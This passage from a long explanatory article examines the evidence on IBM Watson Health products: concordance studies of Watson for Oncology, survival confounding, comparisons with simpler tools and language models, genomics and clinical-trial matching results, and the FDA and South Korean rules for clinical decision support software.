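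The effect of cancer stage is less clear. Zhou and colleagues found higher concordance in stages I to III than in stage IV for every cancer except lung cancer. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, divided the stages between II and III and found almost no overall difference, with 72.7 percent concordance in the earlier stages and 73.4 percent in the later ones. For breast cancer, they found higher concordance in the later stages, the opposite of Zhou and colleagues' result. The two papers also included different studies, so it's hard to tell how much the dividing line matters.

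In Choi and colleagues' paper, Watson and the doctors agreed on treatment for only 6 of the 25 stomach cancer patients with stage IV or recurrent disease, compared with 15 of the 19 at stage III. The paper's text mistakenly says that agreement was more likely for stage IV or recurrent disease, and the 2026 review repeats the error.

### Is a match a sign of good advice?

IBM presented agreement as good news. Its blog reported that Watson had matched the Indian tumor board in 96 percent of lung, 93 percent of rectal and 81 percent of colon cancer cases, though it also included the Korean figure of 49 percent. IBM defended the mismatches too. According to Business Insider, the company's view was that adding AI would have little value if Watson and the doctors always agreed.

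One argument is that agreement shows Watson is as good as a tumor board, and the other is that disagreement shows it can add something. Each is reasonable on its own, but together they let IBM treat almost any agreement rate as a success. To find out whether a disagreement is valuable, somebody has to establish whether Watson or the doctors were right.

An invented example shows how little concordance reveals about this. Suppose that doctors treat 100 patients and choose the best treatment for 80 of them. Two programs then give advice on the same patients:

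| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors right, program agrees | 80 | 60 |
| Doctors right, program disagrees and is wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Doctors wrong, program makes the same mistake | 0 | 20 |
| Doctors wrong, program disagrees and is right | 20 | 0 |
| Concordance | 80% | 80% |
| Program right | 100% | 60% |

Program A would help every patient whose treatment the doctors got wrong. Program B would help nobody, confirm the doctors' mistakes, and harm 20 patients if the doctors followed its advice over their own judgment. Both have a concordance of 80 percent, about the average for Watson. A real program would fall somewhere between them, and a concordance study can't show where.

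When IBM presented three concordance studies in 2017, pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* pointed out that the studies did not suggest the technology could improve decisions. Kim and colleagues wrote that concordance is not a clinical benefit, such as longer survival.

The Thai study by Suwanvecho and colleagues came closest to establishing whether the doctors' choices or Watson's were right. IBM paid for it and several IBM employees were among the authors, but its design was better than most. The researchers compared the treatments that patients at Bumrungrad International Hospital had received with Watson's recommendations. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was which. The panel counted a treatment as acceptable if it fit the hospital's own practice, which favored the hospital's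 doctors.

Watson and the doctors chose identical treatments in 166 of 313 comparisons. In the other 147, the panel rejected Watson's option 75 times and the doctors' option 47 times. Both counts include 28 comparisons in which it rejected both options. The panel would have accepted Watson's advice in 76 percent of all comparisons and the doctors' treatment in 85 percent. The researchers reported a lower figure for Watson, 70 percent, because they did not count 19 comparisons in which only Watson's option was acceptable.

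In the Thai study, the panel found mistakes by both Watson and the doctors. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel thought the chemotherapy Watson recommended was too toxic at that age. For a 70-year-old with more advanced lung cancer, the doctors had given only radiation to relieve symptoms, but the panel thought the patient should have had chemotherapy, as Watson recommended.

These numbers give a rough range for what the product could have achieved. Doctors who always deferred to Watson would have made acceptable choices 76 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Doctors who saw both options and always recognized the acceptable one would have reached 91 percent. Real doctors would fall somewhere in between, depending on how well they could spot bad advice. The study did not test this skill because the treating doctors never saw Watson's suggestions.

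### Did matching patients live longer?

Several Chinese studies found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. In Qingdao, average survival was 30.0 months for matching patients and 16.4 months for the others. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also found better survival among the 117 of 175 patients whose treatment matched. In Shanghai, half of the patients whose treatment did not match had died by 29 months, while fewer than half of the matching patients had died when the study ended. *Clinical Decision Support for High-Risk Stage II Colon Cancer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), co-written by IBM staff, used the same approach to assess the survival benefits of treatment that agreed with Watson.

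The doctors in these studies chose treatments without following Watson, so the results don't show that following it saves lives. In Qingdao, for instance, patients received the treatment the tumor board decided on, and the researchers looked up Watson's recommendations later. Patients counted as matching if their treatment was on Watson's list, and those patients were often less sick to begin with.

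Another invented example shows how this can produce a gap. Of 100 patients with early cancer, 80 survive, and of 100 with late cancer, 20 survive. The choice of treatment makes no difference. If the treatment matches Watson's advice for 75 of the early patients and 40 of the late ones, then 68 of the 115 matching patients survive, or 59 percent, compared with 32 of the other 85, or 38 percent. The matching group does much better only because a larger share of its patients had early cancer.

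The real groups differed in the same way. In Qingdao, 21 percent of the matching patients were in stage I or II, compared with 8 percent of the rest. Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage and still found that matching patients were at much lower risk of dying, so stage may not fully explain the difference. But they adjusted only for the four broad stages. Half of the patients who did not match had the most extensive spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 38 percent of matching patients. And patients who could not pay for Watson's preferred drugs may have been poorer in ways that also affect survival.

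The combination SOX is a better reason to doubt that Watson's choices were responsible. In the group that died sooner, 55 of the 107 patients received SOX, and Tian and colleagues cite research showing that it is about as safe and effective as the alternatives. If so, choosing SOX over a regimen on Watson's list can't have shortened those patients' lives much. The difference in survival was also not significant among patients in stage IV. Aikemu and colleagues were more careful about their own result, and wrote that older age and more complicated disease had probably played a crucial role.

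### Simpler programs and language models

Much simpler software usually agreed with tumor boards more often. In a decision tree, for example, programmers turn a treatment guideline into a series of questions about the patient, and each answer leads to the next question until the program reaches a recommendation. It has no library of articles and learns nothing from training cases. The 2026 review includes these results:

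| Program | Cancer and country | Patients | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OncoDoc2 | Breast, France | 1,624 | 91.7% |
| MATE | Breast, United Kingdom | 1,056 | 93.2% |
| Oncoguide | Colorectal, Netherlands | 109 | 81% |
| EasyOncology | Prostate, Germany | 1,873 | 99% |
| GC-CDSS | Stomach, China | 213 | 93% |
| Lung Cancer Assistant, guideline rules | Lung, United Kingdom | 4,020 | 57% exact, 79% including partial matches |
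| Unnamed decision tree | Basal cell skin cancer, United Kingdom | 304 | 45.1% |

The comparison is not quite fair to Watson. Most of these programs contained the guidelines that the local tumor board was following, so their recommendations were bound to match the board's. The tests also left out difficult cases. In one evaluation of Oncoguide, the researchers had to exclude 16.6 percent of patients because their records lacked needed information. The low figure for skin cancer comes from a program that was used to decide who needed a delicate kind of surgery, but it couldn't take into account the details of the tumor and the patient that this decision depends on.

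In this comparison, Watson's millions of pages did not lead to more agreement with doctors than a well-made flowchart achieved. The clearest example is probably the Chinese program for stomach cancer, which reached 93 percent agreement in China, where Watson reached 54.5 percent. The Chinese program's builders had included Chinese practice from the start. Some of the simpler programs also did things that concordance doesn't measure. MATE identified 61 percent more patients eligible for clinical trials, and French tumor boards followed the guidelines in 93.4 percent of cases with OncoDoc2, up from 79.2 percent before it.

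Researchers have since tested whether language models agree with doctors. The 2026 review found 15 such studies, most of them on a few dozen patients or fewer, and their results vary even more than Watson's. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 scored 16, 50 and 83 percent in three German studies of breast cancer, each with 10 or 20 patients. In a Swiss study of 171 prostate cancer patients, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 93 percent. The wording of the question strongly affects the results, and some researchers asked experts to rate how close the answers were instead of counting matches. Wu and colleagues collected the studies in February 2025, so every model in them is now several generations old.

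Language models solve one of Watson's problems, because a doctor can paste in the local guideline along with the patient's details and nobody has to spend months retraining the software. Adding the guideline improved agreement in one Spanish study of lung cancer. But language models make different mistakes from Watson's. They may invent a plausible treatment or put treatments in the wrong order, as GPT-4o did in some of 138 cases of soft tissue sarcoma. Agreement with a tumor board is as weak a test of a language model's advice as it was of Watson's.

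### Did it help doctors who were not specialists?

Specialists at a large hospital had the least to gain from Watson's advice on cancer. When breast cancer doctors in China looked at its suggestions, they changed their decision in only 5 percent of cases, according to Oehring and colleagues. The Thai researchers, describing the same project, say that Watson raised adherence to guidelines from 89 to 97 percent. Changing 5 percent of decisions can't raise adherence by 8 points across all patients, so the second figure presumably covers a smaller group.

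The best evidence that Watson could help other doctors is from the John Theurer Cancer Center in Hackensack, New Jersey. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 88 breast cancer cases in postmenopausal women. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who normally treated other cancers chose a treatment for a selection of the cases. They then saw Watson's options and data from a company called Cota on the treatment and survival of similar patients, and chose again. Employees of IBM and Cota were among the authors.

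| | Green before | Green after | Red before | Red after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 80.8% | 80.8% | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Other oncologists | 62.5% | 87.9% | 24.5% | 4.7% |

The specialists rarely changed their treatment choices. The other oncologists changed theirs in about 39 percent of cases, and the share of their choices that Watson advised against fell from about a quarter to one in twenty.

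This shows that Watson could persuade oncologists outside their field. Whether it improved their choices is harder to say, because the researchers scored each choice by the color Watson gave it. The test was therefore circular, since it showed doctors a set of answers and then checked whether they gave those answers. The study still has some value because the specialists, before seeing any advice, had picked a green or orange option in 87.9 percent of their readings, so moving toward Watson usually meant moving toward what a specialist would do.

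But by the end, 95.3 percent of the other oncologists' choices were green or orange, compared with 88.5 percent of the specialists'. Some of the other oncologists had probably accepted advice that a specialist would have rejected. Seven of the 88 cases produced most of the specialists' disagreements with Watson, and seeing its advice did not change the specialists' minds. In one of these cases, Watson recommended hormone treatment for an 85-year-old woman whose cancer had spread to several lymph nodes, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy.

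McNamara and colleagues also compared Watson with Cota's records of nearly 15,000 American breast cancer patients. For 19.3 percent of the test cases, the most common treatment among similar patients was one that Watson marked red. The researchers took this to mean that ordinary doctors need decision support. It could equally mean that Watson's criteria for marking a treatment red were too strict, particularly as the hospital's own specialists had chosen red options in 12 percent of their readings.

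Less experienced doctors, who stand to gain the most from an adviser like Watson, are also worse at noticing when software is wrong. The 2026 review describes an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. Health workers diagnosed problems with healing wounds using an AI system that gave deliberately wrong suggestions half the time. Those with more expertise were less likely to accept the wrong suggestions.

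The generalists at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. Their rate of agreement with Watson would be close to 100 percent, higher than in nearly any published study, but it could not show whether the advice was good, because the doctors were getting their decisions from the software.

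## Did the other Watson health products do better?

Watson for Genomics and Watson for Clinical Trial Matching probably did. The first looked for papers, drugs and clinical trials that matched a tumor's mutations, and the second compared patients' records with trials' entry rules. Both tasks were more like answering a quiz clue than choosing a treatment. In tests, the two products found most of what human experts found, and much faster. But researchers rarely checked whether patients benefited, and IBM employees co-wrote all the main studies.

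### The North Carolina study

The figures *60 Minutes* gave for the genomics product came from the University of North Carolina's Lineberger cancer center. Its molecular tumor board, a group of doctors and scientists, met every week to review patients' DNA results. A tumor may have many mutations, most of which make no difference to treatment. The board kept a list of "actionable" genes, in which a mutation might point to a drug on sale or in a trial. Its members had to read constantly to keep the list current.

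For the first year, the university and IBM couldn't agree on what Watson should do, according to Latus, who wrote about the project for the university's alumni. The researchers wanted Watson to look at patients' genomes and choose drugs. IBM wanted data on which drugs had worked for which mutations. Neil Hayes, a doctor at the center, then suggested that Watson simply keep up with new papers and trials. Ned Sharpless, the center's director, recalled that two weeks later IBM had taught Watson to do this.

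*Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing* (Patel, Michelini and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. The board had reviewed 1,018 patients between November 2011 and May 2015. In November 2015 the researchers gave Watson each patient's cancer type and genetic changes, and Watson took about three minutes per patient to report which genes were actionable.

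| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| Reviewed by the board and by Watson | 1,018 |
| Board had found an actionable gene | 703 |
| Watson found an extra one that the university accepted | 323 |
| The extra gene might qualify the patient for a trial | 283 |
| The patient had active cancer and might still need further treatment | 47 |
| Known to have joined a trial as a result | 0 |

Most of the 323 patients could no longer use the information, because by then 145 had no sign of cancer, 98 had died, and 33 had left the study or lost touch. For the remaining 47, the researchers confirmed the results with a standard laboratory test and told the patients' doctors. The researchers did not report that anyone's treatment changed.

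A year before the paper's publication, CBS News' *A.I. making a difference in cancer care* reported that Watson had found the treatments doctors recommended 99 percent of the time. Sharpless repeated the figure in an IBM blog post, *As Seen On 60 Minutes*. It does not appear in the paper, where Watson flagged everything the board had flagged. Both figures measure only how much of the board's list Watson also found, so extra suggestions did not lower its score.

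The other well-known figure, 30 percent, refers to the 323 patients with an extra finding. All these findings came from eight genes that Watson classified as actionable and the board did not. A university committee accepted seven of the genes. One gene, ARID1A, accounted for 176 of the patients, so Watson's contribution was closer to adding seven genes to a list than to making 323 separate discoveries.

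Patel and colleagues anticipated the objection that a hospital could run Watson once, update its list and go back to working by hand. They answered that the list is never finished, because new papers and trials keep appearing and nobody can keep rechecking old patients. This is a good answer, because for nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the new finding depended on a trial that had opened in the month before Watson's analysis.

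But the board had finished reviewing these patients by May, so it could not have known about those trials, even though Sharpless told CBS that the doctors would have acted on the findings "had we known about it at the time of the diagnosis". The doctors had fallen behind in other cases, since the eight genes were still missing from their list in November.

Being eligible for a trial also doesn't mean the drug will work. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that mutations in these genes predict who responds to the proposed drugs. They worried, too, that such a thorough search might give patients too many options.

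Twelve of the paper's 25 authors worked for IBM and another advised it, but a state research fund and the National Institutes of Health funded the work. Latus reports that IBM and the university did not pay each other. The university's doctors were enthusiastic about the product. Nirali Patel, the pathologist who had searched the literature for the board, said that Watson got her past "the icky middle step of sitting in the library". Patel, using Watson, had largely replaced the board, and Sharpless thought this was better than having 20 doctors meet over coffee.

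### Genomics in Tokyo and New York

Researchers at Japan's National Cancer Center Hospital tested Watson more strictly, counting disagreements in both directions. *Evaluating Clinical Genome Sequence Analysis by Watson for Genomics* (Itahashi, Kondo and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with the hospital's specialists on whether each of 785 mutations from 198 patients was pathogenic, meaning that it probably helps to cause the cancer. Watson and the specialists agreed on 89.8 percent. The kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, works out at roughly 0.76, compared with 0.255 for Watson for Oncology in the Korean study of colorectal cancer.

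The researchers and IBM then discussed the 80 disagreements. The researchers judged that Watson had probably raised a false alarm in 24 and missed a pathogenic mutation in 22, including one that is well known in lung cancer. The specialists reversed two of their decisions. A version of Watson from ten months later resolved 46 of the 80 disagreements and created nine new ones, which raised agreement to 94.5 percent.

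Watson also proposed 88 of the 104 drug options that the specialists listed, and 225 others. The specialists wanted stronger evidence before suggesting a drug, while IBM designed Watson to be inclusive and label the evidence for each option. A specialist may like a long, labeled list, but a doctor at a small hospital would have to sort through three times as many options as the specialists listed, some available only in American trials because Watson searched no others.

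The New York Genome Center's glioblastoma project ended with a study of 30 patients, *Sequencing and curation strategies for identifying candidate glioblastoma treatments* (Frank, Koyama and colleagues, 2019). On average, Watson found 71 percent of the genetic variants that the experts had picked out, and 80 percent of its own picks matched theirs. Doctors changed their treatment plan 10 percent of the time, but they were responding to the sequencing results as a whole, so the changes can't be attributed to Watson.

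IBM had promised to cut the interpretation of DNA data from weeks to minutes, and it was right about that step. In an earlier test on one patient, Watson took 10 minutes and human experts took 160 hours, according to *Recent advances in precision oncology research*. But the 30 patients' doctors waited an average of 4.5 months between the arrival of a tumor sample and the meeting about it, and patients with this cancer typically live for about 14 months. Only 1.9 of the 4.5 months came after the sequence data had been processed, so even instant interpretation would have left a wait of more than two and a half months.

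### Matching patients to clinical trials

Hospitals often don't have the staff to match patients to clinical trials by hand. Three studies compared Watson's matches with those of human screeners. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Optimizing Eligibility Screening for Clinical Trials* (Beck, Rammage and colleagues, 2020) covered breast cancer patients at Highlands Oncology Group in Arkansas. *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening* (Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues, 2021) covered breast cancer patients at Mayo Clinic. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence clinical trial matching system* (Alexander, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) covered lung cancer patients in Melbourne.

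| Study | Patients and trials | Agreement with human screeners | Eligible patients found | Ineligible patients ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 239 patients, 4 trials | 81–96% | 91–95% for three trials, 46.7% for the fourth | 76–99% |
| Haddad and colleagues, software alone | 201 patients, 4 trials | 87.6% | 81.1% | 89% |
| Haddad and colleagues, after staff had checked the patients' details | 117 patients, 4 trials | 90.6% | 82.1% | 93.3% |
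| Alexander and colleagues | 102 patients, 10 trials | 91.6% | 83.3% | 93.8% |

The agreement column looks better than it should because most patients don't qualify for most trials. Mayo's percentages imply that only 37 of the 201 patients were eligible, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the screeners 82 percent of the time. Watson found 30 of the 37, missed 7, and also put forward 18 ineligible patients. (The paper's list of errors swaps the 7 and the 18, which doesn't fit its own percentages.) A screener using Watson would have checked 48 patients to find 30 eligible ones, instead of 201 to find 37, which saves useful work if the hospital can accept missing the other seven.

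The Mayo test was also easier than real screening. It compared only four facts about each patient, such as whether the cancer had spread, and left out the rules on earlier treatments and other illnesses that disqualify many people. Experts reviewed the 25 disagreements in the unaided group and attributed 7 to errors by the human screener and 11 to Watson's reading of the record. Watson sometimes took "T3", which can mean a bone in the spine, as a sign that the cancer had reached the bones when it referred to something else.

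The Melbourne hospital had no integrated electronic records, so staff typed in the details and the test did not cover reading notes. Even so, many of the errors were about whether a cancer had spread, especially when it was found early and spread later. The MD Anderson project had also struggled with facts that change over time. Watson checked 11,467 entry rules and marked 8,088 of them, about 70 percent, as needing more information or a person's judgment.

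The time savings are more convincing. At Highlands, screening 90 patients for three trials took 110 minutes by hand and 24 minutes with Watson. IBM was already quoting these times in March 2018, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *AI drives 80% increase in clinical trial enrollment* (2018), nearly two years before the study came out. *A Pilot Study to Implement an Artificial Intelligence (AI) System* (Jin, Haddad and colleagues, 2019) tested Watson on 35 Mayo patients with gastrointestinal cancers and 50 trials. The average time per patient fell from 30.5 to 10.1 minutes. Watson found 7.66 possible trials per patient, compared with 1.97 by hand, but the researchers had not yet checked how many of the extra trials were real matches.

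### What raised enrollment at Mayo Clinic?

In March 2018, Mayo Clinic and IBM announced that enrollment in Mayo's breast cancer drug trials had risen by an average of 80 percent in the 11 months after the clinic began using Watson in July 2016. Over 18 months, enrollment averaged 6.3 patients a month, up from 3.5, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic sees 80% increase in breast cancer clinical trial enrollment*. The conference abstract with these figures, *Impact of a cognitive computing clinical trial matching system* (Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues), had an IBM employee as a co-author.

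Mayo introduced the system in January 2016 and launched it a second time in July. *How Mayo Clinic and IBM Watson dramatically improved clinical trial enrollment* (Fischer, 2018) describes how, after the first launch, nurses and doctors had to fit the screening around their other work, some of them at six in the morning or on weekends. They screened about 25 percent of patients in the first week and 15 percent in the second, and then people stopped using the system.

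Mayo brought in an engineer to redesign the work. The breast cancer program's seven study coordinators would each spend an hour a day screening the next day's patients and give the doctors a list of possible trials before each visit. The clinic also began educating patients about trials, and the 80 percent increase came after these changes.

The first launch failed with much the same software, so Watson was not enough by itself. Nobody tried the seven coordinators without Watson, so the study can't separate their effect from the software's, and enrollment also depends on which trials are open. But the software probably did matter, because the coordinators could hardly have screened every patient without it. At the speeds in the gastrointestinal pilot, seven hours of work would cover about 14 patients by hand and about 41 with Watson. The joint announcement was suitably careful, saying only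 that use of the system "has been associated with" higher enrollment.

### Drug discovery and imaging

Watson for Drug Discovery, which was also partly a search tool, did badly. IBM sold it to drug companies as a set of modules, including a search engine for chemists, and its partners included Pfizer, Sanofi and Johnson & Johnson. In April 2019, STAT reported that IBM was halting development and sales because of disappointing revenue, according to BigDATAwire's *IBM's Watson Retreat Highlights AI Shortcomings* (2019).

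IBM told The Register (2019) that the product was "staying on the market", but Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery* (2019) reported that IBM would keep serving existing customers and would no longer market or develop it. IBM said it would concentrate on clinical trials, which it called a bigger market and a better use of its technology. Poor sales suggest that customers were not convinced, but they don't prove that the tool failed to help chemists.

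IBM entered medical imaging mostly by buying Merge Healthcare, and kept the business until it sold Watson Health. BigDATAwire reported that some industry experts thought AI tools like Watson would suit diagnostic imaging better than drug research.

### Did the narrower tasks make the difference?

The trial-matching product was easier to evaluate because a trial's rules are written down, and a reviewer can check the patient's record to see, for example, whether the tumor tested positive for a particular protein. The Mayo researchers could therefore tell whether Watson or the screener had made a mistake, while most studies of Watson for Oncology could report only that it and the doctors disagreed.

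Genomics falls somewhere in between. It is a matter of fact whether a trial accepts patients with a certain mutation, but it may be unsettled whether the mutation helps cause the cancer. In Tokyo, the hospital's investigators and IBM's still disagreed on 13 of the 80 disputed mutations after discussing them. The studies of both products, like those of the cancer adviser, did not show whether patients lived longer.

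The studies of these products were also less independent than those of Watson for Oncology. Three IBM employees, Anita Preininger, Irene Dankwa-Mullan and Gretchen Purcell Jackson, co-wrote all three accuracy studies of trial matching. Nine of the 13 people who wrote the Highlands study worked for IBM or the drug company Novartis. Several hospitals in South Korea and China published results on Watson for Oncology without IBM authors, as Kim et al. did. It is reasonable to suspect that outsiders would have reported somewhat lower scores for the narrower products.

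Other groups' results at least make the trial-matching scores believable. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based clinical trial matching system in Chinese patients* reports 93 to 98 percent accuracy on two liver cancer trials, though that system found only 52 to 84 percent of the eligible patients. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarizes a newer test on 3,804 patients, in which screening time fell from about 120 minutes to about 30, including the time doctors spent reviewing the results.

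According to *From matching to facilitation*, accuracy is no longer the main obstacle to enrolling patients in clinical trials. The paper cites a language-model system from the National Institutes of Health that judges whether a patient meets each entry rule almost as well as expert clinicians do. Yet fewer than 5 percent of adults with cancer join a trial, a share that has barely changed in two decades.

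## Why was Watson for Oncology sold without a clinical trial?

No regulator in the United States or South Korea required a trial, and IBM had little to gain from running one voluntarily. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but IBM had not run a clinical trial of it. According to Scientific American, the evidence then consisted of conference abstracts. All but one of the studies came from a paying customer or had IBM staff among the authors.

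### The rules before 2016

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Programs that highlight suspicious areas on a mammogram have long counted as devices, but the status of a program that advised a doctor was much less clear. According to Mondaq's *What's the Deal with Watson*, the FDA might regulate such a program as a moderate-risk device, decide not to enforce the rules, or not consider it a device at all. The agency had issued guidance on mobile apps but none on clinical decision support.

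Regulation would have required an outside review of the evidence, but not necessarily a clinical trial. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually sell it after showing that it is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, often without new clinical data.

The FDA was relaxed about IBM's work. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in November 2013, Jeffrey Shuren, the agency's head of devices, listed WatsonPaths, IBM's experimental system for medical questions, among the things "that we are not touching" in any substantive way, and called such work terrific. He was more worried about a phone app that told people whether a spot on their skin might be melanoma. The app had missed nine out of ten melanomas and advised people with supposedly low-risk spots to keep an eye on them instead of seeing a doctor.

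IBM wanted more certainty than an official's remark could give. IBM vice president Zachary Lemnios testified at the same hearing, and the Health IT Now Coalition's *Coalition Applauds Energy and Commerce Health Subcommittee for Examining Federal Regulations* quotes him thanking the sponsors of the SOFTWARE Act. The bill would have left the FDA in control of software that acts directly on a patient and moved software that only informs a clinician to a new system of oversight, which Congress and the administration had yet to design. Shuren told the committee that the bill was unnecessary.

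By January 2015 IBM was telling Congress that Watson was not a device like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy trials, according to the Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress* (2015). Eric Topol, who was using Watson in his research on patients with unidentified conditions, agreed because a doctor made the final diagnosis. Arthur Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, thought such software should go through clinical trials like other devices, and warned, "You don't want to get seduced into thinking we've solved every problem." Three years later, the leaked IBM slides alarmed Topol and other experts.

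IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, though it told STAT that only a fraction went toward the regulation of health software, Fierce Healthcare reported. Congress exempted some health software from FDA regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. IBM had announced its cancer adviser as a commercial product almost four years earlier, so the exemption can't explain why the company first sold it without a trial. Until then, IBM relied on an unclear rule that the FDA showed no interest in enforcing.

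### The four conditions

The Cures Act excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The table applies them to Watson for Oncology as hospitals used it in 2017.

| Condition | Watson for Oncology | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace | Used facts such as age and cancer stage, usually typed in by staff | Yes |
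| It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | Used the patient's details and a library of journals and guidelines, but also doctors' preferences | Probably |
| It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Gave doctors a color-coded list of treatments | Yes |
| Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the advice independently, and not to rely primarily on it | Supplied articles about each treatment, but not the reason for its color | Doubtful |

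Congress left the FDA to interpret the conditions. The agency published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law.

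The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency had not asked for public comment, which was unusual for such large changes. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains the main changes. Software that offers a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A decision's urgency now matters only for the fourth condition. Neither change would have made much difference to Watson for Oncology, which listed several options for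 decisions that could usually wait a few days.

Watson for Genomics would be less likely to meet the first condition. The FDA regards a patient's genetic sequence as a pattern, and its guidance classifies software that recommends drugs based on a file of genetic variants as a device. Watson for Genomics did much the same thing, so the agency would probably regulate it today.

### Could a doctor review the basis of the advice?

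The fourth condition is the difficult one for Watson for Oncology. The current guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, includes an example that closely resembles Watson, a program that uses the results of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient. The program is exempt if it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the basis of the ranking, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings on the drugs' labels.

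In a second example, a program ranks treatments for depression in the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA would regulate that program as a device.

Watson for Oncology was between the two. It did better than the depression program because it supplied articles and drug information. But its ranking wasn't based on those articles, as the Korean surgeon Taewoo Kang discovered with the taxane study. He could review the evidence he was given, but it didn't explain the advice.

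IBM could probably have fixed this without running a trial. The guidance allows an expert panel to produce the recommendations, as long as the maker describes the method in plain language and says what data it relied on. For Watson for Oncology, that would have meant telling customers that one or two doctors had trained it for each cancer on a few hundred invented patients. The FDA also recommends describing the results of any studies that tested the software, which would have shown buyers how few there were. These are recommendations, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

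The law also depends on what the maker intends, which made it easier for IBM to comply because it had always said that the doctor decides. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, explained that the FDA usually has to accept a company's statements about how it means its product to be used. If the company says that doctors should check the advice, the product's status would probably not change even if the company knew that they didn't.

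Evans and Ossorio saw one way around this. They argued that the FDA need not accept a company's stated intent when it is implausible, so it could also reject a claim that doctors can review software that is too opaque for anyone to follow. They suggested showing a program's output to a group of doctors and asking whether it made sense to them. The 2014 pilot of Watson for Oncology resembled such a test, and the six doctors who took part asked for more information on how the software ranked treatments.

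The exemption also puts software outside the FDA's usual system for reporting injuries and malfunctions. If a doctor ignores the maker's instructions and relies on exempt software as the main basis for a decision, the doctor is generally liable for any harm. The Health Care Blog's *Hey Watson, Can I Sue You?* proposed that courts treat Watson like a medical resident and apply malpractice law instead of product liability. Either approach would have left IBM with less to fear from lawsuits than most makers of medical products have.

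### South Korea

South Korea mattered to IBM because several hospitals there bought Watson for Oncology early. Yoon Sup Choi, a Korean venture capitalist who had written a book on AI in health care, told STAT that the country's regulators did not require a trial before the product was sold either.

South Korea has since tightened its rules. In November 2017 the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (2017) issued a guideline on approving medical devices that use big data and AI. Its *Guidance on the Review and Approval of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Medical Devices* (2023) gives clinical decision support as an example of what it covers. By 2025 AI that provided such support typically needed the ministry's approval, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). A company selling a product like Watson for Oncology would therefore probably face regulatory review in South Korea now,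 but might still avoid it in the United States if it explained the product's recommendations well enough.

Doctors at Kang's hospital in Busan treated the product as advice. Staff used it mainly when they disagreed or when a case seemed suitable, and the doctor made the final decision, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea*. Kang said that this usually took 20 to 30 minutes per patient. IBM sold the product partly on saving doctors' time, but reviewing its advice properly is slow.

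### IBM's finances

By the middle of 2017 IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. The decline began in the spring of 2012, just after the agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering, and lasted throughout the development of Watson for Oncology. In the latest quarter revenue had also fallen in the division built around Watson, which was supposed to be the company's future. IBM employed 7,000 people in Watson Health and saw health care as a $200 billion market over the next several years.

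IBM's cancer products were bringing in very little compared with the more than $4 billion it had spent on its health business. In 2018, IBM counted 84,000 patients for its cancer and genomics products. At $200 to $1,000 per patient, that would have brought in between $17 million and $84 million, not counting consulting, even if hospitals had paid for every patient.

IBM needed many more hospitals to sign up quickly. A trial would have taken years, and IBM's existing customers were not asking for one. A startup would have needed a trial to persuade its first customers, but IBM had persuaded them with *Jeopardy!* and the name of a famous hospital. A good result might have won IBM some more hospitals, but a mediocre one could have damaged the Watson brand in banking and retail as well. Choi said that if "the result of the clinical trial is not very good," with only a marginal benefit from Watson,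 it would be bad news for the whole company.

Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager who has written books about the company, thought IBM was spending too little on the product and too much on promises. He calculated that it had spent about 11.5 times its annual earnings to develop its mainframe computer in the 1960s, equivalent to $137 billion in 2017. "IBM ought to quit trying to cure cancer," he said. IBM replied that Watson and its other new businesses had grown by more than $20 billion in three years.

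### Parachutes

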